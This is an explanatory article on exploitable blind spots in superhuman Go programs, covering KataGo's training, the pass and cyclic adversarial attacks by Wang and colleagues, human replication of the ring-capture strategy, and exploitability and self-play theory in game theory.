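# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman game-playing systems and what they imply

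## Go, the programs that play it, and what "superhuman" measures

A blind spot in a game-playing program is a narrow, repeatable class of situations in which an otherwise very strong program fails badly but much weaker players have no trouble. The best-documented blind spots are in programs for Go, an old Chinese board game for two players. These programs beat the best human professionals, but since 2022 researchers and amateur players have repeatedly beaten them with strategies that a good amateur can learn and that would fail against a novice. People now cite these defeats in arguments about artificial intelligence generally, mostly about whether great skill in a field extends to all of it and, if it does not, what that implies for dangerous AI systems. How much the defeats prove depends on how Go works, how the programs choose their moves, and what people mean by "superhuman".

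### The rules of Go

The full board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. KDE's *Kigo*, a free Go program, also offers 9 by 9 and 13 by 13 boards for easier games. Black and White take turns placing one stone on a vacant intersection. Once placed, a stone never moves, and it leaves the board only if it is captured.

Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group. Diagonal neighbours do not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and takes its stones off the board.

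A single black stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, the empty points directly above, below, left and right of it. If White plays on three of them while Black plays elsewhere, the stone is in atari, which means that White can capture it on the next move. If Black then adds a stone on the fourth point, the two stones form a group with three liberties, all around the new stone. If Black plays elsewhere again, White plays on the fourth point and removes the stone. The same rule applies to larger groups. A group of forty stones with one liberty left can be captured in one move, and a loss of that size usually decides the game.

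An eye is a vacant point that a group encloses. Under most rules, a player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something. White can therefore play inside a black group's only eye after filling all its outside liberties, because that move captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, White would have to fill both at once, which is impossible, so the group is alive whatever White does. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, because the opponent can capture it whenever they choose. When two opposing groups without two eyes surround each other, their survival depends on a race to fill each other's liberties. The group with more liberties generally wins, so a player who miscounts them can lose the group.

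Two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Each player scores one for every point they occupy or surround, and White receives komi, a bonus for moving second that is typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Programs often play under stricter rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the main study of the defeats, used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer scores the board automatically. An uncaptured dead stone can then keep the territory around it from counting, so a player who is winning can lose by passing too early.

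When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. Two of these handicap stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional given nine would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How the programs choose a move

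For decades, the methods that worked in chess did not work well in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, recounts that nobody could write down good enough rules of thumb for judging a position, so programs had to learn from examples. The breakthrough came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles according to Fortune (2016). AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026).

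The first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successors did not use them, and nearly all strong Go programs now follow the method of one successor, AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, as a first guess at what is worth playing, and a number that estimates how the game will end. People call these two parts the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero they are two outputs of one network.

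The program then looks ahead, using Monte Carlo tree search (here simply tree search). The tree starts as the current position alone. At each step the program walks down the tree, picking one move at every position it passes, until it comes to a position that the tree does not yet contain. It adds that position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages for every position along the way. KataGo, the program that matters most in what follows, picks at each point of the walk the move with the highest value of

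V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average evaluation of everything the search has so far found behind that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier steps that went through it, and T is the total of N over all the available moves. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network likes and that the search has so far neglected.

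As an invented example, suppose the search has taken 100 steps. Move A has had 80 of them, with V = 0.60 and P = 0.5. Move B has had 19, with V = 0.50 and P = 0.2. Move C has had one, with V = 0.55 and P = 0.001. The formula gives about 0.67 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.56 for C, so the next step goes to A. If the averages stay the same, B gets another step after just under eighty more, but C does not get its second until roughly the ten-thousandth step, even though its only evaluation so far was better than B's average. This selectivity is deliberate and is a large part of why tree search works. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero beat the conventional chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The drawback is that the network steers the search. The search spends few steps on a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely, and when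 the value network evaluates a position wrongly, the error affects the averages until the search goes deep enough to correct it.

When the steps run out, the program chooses its move based on how many steps went through each candidate, and usually plays the one with the most. These steps are called *visits*, and the number of visits per move is the standard measure of how much a program searches. With one visit, the program doesn't look ahead and plays straight from the policy network. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

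The network gets its knowledge from self-play, that is, from games of the program against itself. Training begins with random parameters, and the first games are nonsense. The program picks every move for both sides by tree search, and the finished game yields a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network so as to reduce, over the positions of many such games, the quantity

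(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the network's estimate of the result, p its probability for each move, and π the share of the search that each move received; the sum runs over all moves. The first term pulls the value estimate towards what actually happened. The second pulls the policy towards the moves that search came to prefer. Since search with a given network normally finds better moves than the network alone, the target is always somewhat stronger than the network that learns from it. The improved network makes the next round of search better, that search supplies a better target, and so on. AlphaZero went through 700,000 rounds of adjustment, and in Go it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee after eight hours, on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

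The programmers add some randomness because the network would otherwise keep training on the moves it already favors. In KataGo's self-play, random noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the first-move probabilities, so the games include some moves the network would not have proposed. Every position in the training data still comes from a game between near-identical players, so the program can have weaknesses that such players never exploit.

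David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo, which follows the same recipe, in 2019. Its first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, using about a fiftieth of the computation behind comparable programs. Part of the saving came from training the network to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as the result, so that after a loss the training signal shows which region it misjudged. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own machines. By 2022 the strongest network had been trained for at least 15,881 processor-days, by the estimate of Wang and colleagues, and KataGo's training site announced another very strong network in April 2026. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) calls KataGo the strongest open-source Go system. Its openness matters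 here as much as its strength, because anyone can download a copy and play against it for as long as they like.

### What a rating measures

Go players, like chess players, measure strength with Elo ratings. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, about 91% with a lead of 400 points, and about 98% with a lead of 700. The formula can also estimate a rating lead from game results. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

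The best programs now rarely play top professionals without a handicap, so their ratings on the human scale are estimates. Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed it would beat the best living player, then rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, so they rated it 400 points higher. They then used games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. They put its 2022 network at about 2738 with no search, which is the level of a weak professional, about 3063 with 8 visits, and about 4500 with 512. Tseng and colleagues later set the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits and put KataGo at about 5124 with 4,096 visits. The highest rating any human has reached is 3877, and by the rating formula a player at that level would win about one game in 1,300 against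 KataGo with 4,096 visits.

These figures are rough. Twenty straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the whole chain of comparisons assumes that if A is far above B and B is above C, then A is even further above C. But the margins are so wide that the conclusion that these programs are superhuman would hold even if the figures were off by a good deal. The figures also show that "superhuman" describes a network together with an amount of search, since the same 2022 network plays at the level of a weak professional with one visit and beyond human reach with 512.

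A recent match provides a check that does not depend on the chain. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one while receiving two handicap stones in every game, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours a game. He started the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points, avoided complicated fighting, held on to territory and won by 11.5. Observers had thought even one win would be a success. Shin played sound Go rather than relying on a trick, so the size of his head start is a fair indication of the gap between the best human and the program in normal play.

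None of these measurements guarantees a minimum level of performance. A rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has played, weighting each kind of opponent by how often it appeared. Suppose a program wins 98% of its games against a pool of strong players, which puts it about 676 points above them. If one game in a thousand then brings an opponent with a strategy that always beats it, its overall win rate falls to 97.9% and its measured lead shrinks by less than nine points, well within the noise of most ratings. If nobody in the pool knows the strategy, the rating does not change at all. Elo measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does against ordinary opponents. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least, and measuring that requires a deliberate search for such an opponent.

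The people closest to the Go results now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI and helped lead the attacks on KataGo, told the magazine that he had struggled with whether the word still applied, and that his team had "started saying 'typically superhuman'".

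## How KataGo was beaten

The project that beat KataGo grew out of a board position that Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, had constructed by hand and that KataGo misplayed. Their paper prints an example in which Black has several columns of stones, with two empty points between neighboring columns. Whenever White plays on one of the two points, Black must answer on the other. If Black always does so, the columns join into a wall, the large white group behind it dies, and Black wins. This takes patience and hardly any skill, but when KataGo played both sides from the position, Black lost 40% of the games.

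But such a position is very unlikely to come up in a real game. To find a weakness that matters in play, the team trained an opponent that starts from an empty board, makes only legal moves, and steers KataGo into positions it misjudges. This new program is called the adversary, and KataGo is called the victim.

### Training a program against one opponent

The adversary's one advantage over an ordinary player is that it can give KataGo's network any position and read the output. It has no access to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which does not learn from its losses. Anyone who downloads KataGo or can run a commercial Go program on their own machine can also query the network this way and play against a frozen copy.

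A stronger Go program, or KataGo itself with more time to search, would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone would not have shown a blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for non-transitive results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. An adversary with such results is probably exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, since its general strength cannot explain them.

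Training follows the AlphaZero method, except that the adversary plays every game against a frozen KataGo network instead of a copy of itself. The adversary's network starts from random parameters. It has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. Training uses only the positions in which the adversary is to move, because including KataGo's turns would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

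The adversary's tree search also had to change. In ordinary tree search, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. This makes sense in self-play, where both sides use the same network, but the predictions would be wrong against KataGo. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position with KataGo to move, it runs KataGo's policy network on that position and samples a reply from the resulting probabilities. On the adversary's own turns, the search picks moves in much the usual way.

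Suppose a trap has an obvious defence, but KataGo's policy network gives that defence a probability of only 2%. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so it eventually finds the defence and rejects the trap. The adversary's search samples replies from KataGo's policy network, so it encounters the defence about once in fifty tries. The trap's average value therefore stays high, and the adversary plays it.

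This method predicts KataGo's moves almost perfectly when KataGo plays without search. With search, KataGo plays better than its policy network, so the adversary underestimates it. Running KataGo's full search every time the adversary simulates a KataGo move would fix the problem, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move against a KataGo with 4,096. Wang and colleagues used the original method for nearly all their experiments, including games in which KataGo searched deeply.

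An untrained adversary loses practically every game against full-strength KataGo, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's extra training targets, the score and the owner of each point, help it learn even from losses. The team also used a curriculum, a series of opponents of rising difficulty. KataGo's developers publish snapshots of the network from throughout its training. The adversary started against an old snapshot and moved to a later one whenever its win rate passed 50%. Once it could beat the newest network when it played without search, the team raised that network's number of visits, roughly doubling it each time, and soon also raised the win-rate threshold to 75%. The longer of the two main runs had 28 stages and ended with the newest network at 131,072 visits.

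### The pass attack

The first adversary wins with very little Go strategy. It takes territory in one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and leaves some weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but it passes instead because it is far ahead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while its stray stones keep KataGo from scoring the much larger area around them.

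This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

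*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022), the workshop version of the paper, claimed a win rate of over 99% when KataGo used no search and over 80% when it searched enough to be "near-superhuman". Many Go players were unimpressed, and some were angry. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, they pointed out that two people finishing such a game would agree that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would win easily. On this view, KataGo had played correctly under human rules and lost only because the researchers scored the game under different ones.

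Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied that KataGo had trained under the rules of the test. Its network receives the rules as an input, and no other rule set was more common in its training games. The test rules automatically remove only those dead stones that could not survive even if their owner made any number of moves in a row. KataGo had not secured its area well enough for that, so none of the area-scoring rule sets it supports would have given it the win. The setting that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents was off.

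Several critics changed their minds. One, a regular Go player, had called the result an artefact of the scoring but later wrote that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions. The best evidence for the later view is that KataGo stops passing in these positions when it is allowed to search ahead. The search finds that KataGo loses if both sides pass, so it chooses another move. If KataGo had been playing to win under human rules, more search would not have changed its move.

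The pass attack exposed a real defect in KataGo's network, but the defect hardly matters in normal use, when KataGo searches before it moves. According to a participant in the discussion, David Wu reproduced the mistaken passes with the policy network alone but could not get them with even a tiny amount of search. This did not trouble him, since the policy network is only meant to suggest moves for the search to check. Wang and colleagues later found that the attack could survive a little search. At 8 visits the adversary still won 15% of its games, or 88% if it predicted KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits it won only 8% even with exact prediction, and at 32 the attack no longer worked. KataGo with 8 visits is about as strong as a professional near the bottom of the world's top 500, so the early claim about near-superhuman play did not hold up.

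The defect also took little skill to exploit. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random moves and passed whenever passing would win.

To block the attack, the team added a rule that KataGo may not pass until its only legal moves lie inside territory it holds beyond doubt, meaning that the opponent could not capture the surrounding stones even with unlimited moves in a row. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits on each side, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original. The rule also created a small new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. A KataGo that may not pass has to destroy its own group, and another adversary in the project learned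 to set up such positions.

### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the procedure with a new adversary against the patched KataGo. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from every stage of training. Early in training, the adversary beat only an old, weak network, and the expert could find no pattern in the adversary's tricks. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the newest network without search. It let KataGo build one large group with few liberties and left many of its own stones around the group open to capture. KataGo then often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect two parts of it, and the adversary captured the whole group on the next move.

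This trick failed against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because even a short look-ahead reveals a capture that is one move away. From about 270 million training steps on, the adversary mostly attacked rings of stones. By around 500 million steps, it had learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance, and it began to beat opponents that searched.

Wang and colleagues describe in detail one game that shows how the finished method works. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary plays White. White opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also be well ahead. At move 20 White starts building a small, compact group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge, and KataGo takes the centre.

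At move 74 White begins to use the dead stones, which KataGo's stones surround. Over roughly the next hundred moves, White surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside and leads KataGo to connect them into a ring. The top left of the board now has a small white group in the middle, a ring of black stones around it, and a looser chain of white stones around the ring. White can capture the ring by filling all its liberties, unless Black first captures some of the white stones or connects the ring to other black stones.

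According to the paper, the moves needed to save the ring would be trivial for any human at KataGo's usual level, and even someone who had played for a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere instead, and at move 189 White closes the last way out. The game is then lost for KataGo, although it goes on for another 109 moves.

In a typical game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% until almost the end, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change much more slowly. KataGo's network evaluates a ring of this kind as almost impossible to capture, probably because of how it counts liberties.

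The adversary's result depends heavily on one capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, in which the adversary won mostly by more than 100 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5. The expert also looked at ten of the adversary's losses. In all ten, KataGo had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured it at once or on its next turn, but played elsewhere and let KataGo rescue the stones. This was partly because of the low-compute prediction method. The adversary's search predicted that KataGo would keep neglecting the ring, so delaying the capture seemed safe. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but most of the moves that saved it were also ordinary ways of finishing a game with a large lead.

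The adversary formed rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

### Win rates, search and cost

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the matches below. "Passing rule" refers to the patch against the pass attack. The team also played matches without the patch, to make sure that the new adversary was not just exploiting a side effect of it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
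|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits matter most because KataGo is far beyond any human at that setting and chance has little effect over a thousand games. The bottom two rows are less precise. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 84%, so the apparent drop between one million and ten million visits could be chance. Still, KataGo lost most of these games, even when it searched nearly 17,000 times as much as its opponent.

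More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and had it choose again with more search. It picked a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000. The games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

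The final version was trained against much deeper search and set deeper traps. The team compared 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 of the final version's wins at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible continuations. When the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion, it chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use even in tournaments against each other. More search therefore makes the attack harder, but no practical amount would make KataGo safe.

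Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Searching more than that did not help and may have hurt it. The adversary's skill comes from what it has learned about KataGo, and looking further ahead adds little.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100, which is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of that computation was used late in training, because games against a deeply searching victim take more of it to generate. The adversary trained on about a million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. A version from partway through the run, after 1,206 GPU-days or 7.6% of KataGo's total, already won 94% of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, and one from after 750 GPU-days won 65%. The weakness could therefore have been exposed with less computation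 than the strongest version required. All these figures depend on having a victim that anyone can copy, query and play a million times without its changing, which people facing a hostile system could not count on.

### Playing the attack by hand

The cyclic adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. These matches were slightly unfair to the adversaries, whose searches still predicted KataGo's moves instead of a human's. The team doubts that this mattered much, and a larger trial supports that view. For a month, anyone could play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice rank. The team had therefore found the circle it was looking for, in which a novice beats the adversary,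 the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human professional in normal play.

A weak program had found the strategy, which suggested that a person might be able to use it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the authors, studied the adversary's game records and then played against several programs without computer assistance. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) calls him an amateur. The 2023 explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6 dan, near the top of the amateur scale, and compares that to an international master in chess. A player of that strength could not expect to win a normal game against these programs.

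Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team was running on KGS, and the strongest program available there at the time. News reports said he won 14 games out of 15, and the team's own record, *Human games*, confirms the count. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the program a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time, although nine would normally decide a game in advance.

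He also beat a newer KataGo network and Leela Zero, an independent open-source program based on the AlphaZero method, each running at 100,000 visits. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. This is clearly worse than his record on KGS, though nine games are too few to tell how much worse.

A person carries out the attack in the same stages as the software. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the surroundings so that KataGo's best local move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Throughout, he needed ordinary Go skill to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The explainer advises readers not to worry if they seem to be losing the race for liberties, because the program will usually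 ignore the threat and play elsewhere. The attack can succeed without precise play. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many defects at move 141, and KataGo could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

Other people have won with the same method. Wang and colleagues list human wins with it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The method may not require a player of Pelrine's level. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that the player RobertJasiek started in February 2023, another member mentioned that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club player, had reported success with it two months earlier. This is a second-hand report about one person, so it shows at most that someone below expert level can learn the method.

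In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader objected that it was misleading to say people had beaten KataGo, because an algorithm had discovered the strategy using around a tenth of KataGo's training compute. The explainer's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time and still get the credit for their wins. Pelrine also had to adapt a general idea from the software to each new position, since no memorised sequence of moves would have worked. Both have a point. Pelrine's games show that the blind spot is simple enough for a person to understand and use unaided, but they give no evidence that people would have found it on their own. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and the researchers behind the attack know of nobody who had used the trick before, which suggests that people would not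 have found it without the algorithm.

The weakness was already partly known. Wu wrote in the thread begun by RobertJasiek that he had tested several programs on ring-shaped groups when the problem first came up, in about 2020 or 2021, and that all of them misjudged such groups. It looked like a curiosity at the time because rings that matter almost never form in normal games. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the problem when they trained their adversary, which provided a reliable way to make the rings appear.

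### Other programs

Pelrine could adjust his play to each opponent. To test whether the attack would work without adjustment, the team also ran the trained adversary against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicted the replies.

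These rates are low and rest on only thirteen wins, but a novice-level player should win no games against programs that even the best humans almost never beat. Tony Wang calculated in the comments on the explainer that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3245, which is in the top 250. The adversary is far weaker than that at Go and won its games by capturing rings, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo must share the blind spot to some degree. An attack developed on a program anyone can download may therefore also work on one that nobody outside a company can inspect.

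In one case, the attack works less well against a weaker opponent. As the adversary got better at beating the newest KataGo network playing without search, its win rate against a very early network fell. The team's Go expert doubts that the early network is any better at recognizing the danger. It plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happen to save the ring-shaped group. The newest network wastes fewer moves and so leaves the group undefended.

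Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions with rings and found that all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary has low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo mainly because it trained only on KataGo, though some programs may also happen to prefer moves that make the trap harder to set.

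## Playing strength and exploitability in Go and other games

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's trouble with rings, but they also play Go and use the same training method. To find out whether strong programs in general have such weaknesses, researchers need a measure of worst-case performance that works in any game. Game theory provides one, called exploitability, and researchers have estimated it for programs that play poker and other card games, fighting games, and several other games.

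### Exploitability and best responses

The measure applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Every such game has a value, which is the average result that a perfect player can secure whatever the opponent does. A best response to a strategy is a counter-strategy that does as well against it as any could. The exploitability of a strategy s is then

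v − u(s, b)

where v is the value of the game and u(s, b) is the average payoff of s against a best response b. A perfect strategy has exploitability 0.

In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, since neither player has an advantage. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of always choosing rock is 0 − (−1) = 1. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response. It wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4. A player who mixes all three equally breaks even on average against any opponent and has exploitability 0. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

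The equal mix is safe, but it also wins nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) show a similar tradeoff in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker. Their program uses its opponent's earlier hands to find mistakes it can exploit. It won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand from a set of weak opponents, against about 0.5 for a similar program that had trained only against versions of itself. So low exploitability and large winnings against ordinary opponents do not imply each other.

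Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a true best response, which in the worst case means searching the whole game tree. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that this was feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go around 10^170. In games of that size, researchers instead train an attacker, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. No attacker can do better than a best response, so the attacker's result is a lower bound on exploitability.

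KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits, for an average payoff of 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1, or about 0.92 after allowing for chance in a thousand games. The 72% loss rate at ten million visits gives a lower bound of only 0.44. KataGo may be less exploitable with more search, or this adversary may only be further from a best response.

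This is only a lower bound on exploitability, so failed attacks on a program are weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. For example, someone who tries only rock and scissors against the rock-heavy player above will find no weakness, because rock breaks even and scissors loses, although paper would win.

Very different players can also have high exploitability. A program that plays random moves in Go has an exploitability of practically 1, hardly more than KataGo's. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, where always folding has an exploitability of 1 and a rough approximation of perfect play has 1.01, but the second strategy was much harder for their attacker to learn to beat. Exploitability measures how much a best response wins, not how hard that response is to find.

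In Go, it is the circle of results between KataGo, its adversary and a novice that rules out mere weakness.

### What self-play guarantees

Many people expected self-play to remove weaknesses of this kind, since a program that trains against itself is constantly rewarded for finding its own flaws. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) still describes zero-sum self-play as leading naturally to more robust play. Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who worked on that paper, had also worked on the attack on KataGo.

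A theorem supports this expectation, but it concerns an idealised procedure. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player always plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, so their exploitability shrinks towards zero.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the averaging matters. Suppose a program starts with rock and repeatedly switches to the best response to its latest version. It cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever. Each version beats the one before it, so the program seems to improve at every step, yet every version has exploitability 1. With fictitious play, the program also starts with rock and moves to paper, but it responds to its whole history instead of only its latest version. It keeps playing paper until paper makes up enough of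 that history for scissors to do better, and later it returns to rock. The runs get longer and longer, while the average over the whole history approaches one third for each move.

Ordinary self-play in Go does not meet the conditions of the theorem on fictitious play. Each new network is a slight adjustment of the last one, not an exact best response, and it trains on fairly recent games. At the end, people download a single network rather than an average over the program's history. Training time is also limited, while fictitious play is only guaranteed to converge in the long run.

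In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, both players see the whole board, so perfect play exists that needs no randomness, and a program that found it would not cycle between strategies. KataGo is too far from perfect for this to help. Wang and colleagues assumed from the start that it had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game so large. They expected self-play to have removed the weak spots that are easy to find, but not those that a near-copy of the program never finds. This limit of self-play is one suspected cause of the trouble with rings.

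### Does strong play become transitive?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gave another reason to expect few such surprises at KataGo's level. It argues that the games people enjoy have a common shape when all possible strategies are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The shape resembles a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, very wide somewhere in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. A beginner's style can beat one rival and lose to another, but among experts the better player mostly wins.

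"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can have extremely long cycles of strategies at intermediate playing strength, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof assumes that both players can use their early moves to send each other signals before the result is settled. Strategies can then be designed to identify themselves first and afterwards win or lose on purpose, depending on the opponent. If each player can send n bits of information, there are about 2^n strategies among which any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a single cycle containing all of them. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such strategies. In Go, where players could use half the board for signalling, there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

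No sensible player would use such contrived strategies. The claim about the narrow top rests instead on data. Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in samples of strategies from nine games, and records of human games fit it too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, a 2021 study of human games, puts the widest part between 1300 and 1700 Elo, roughly the range of club players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

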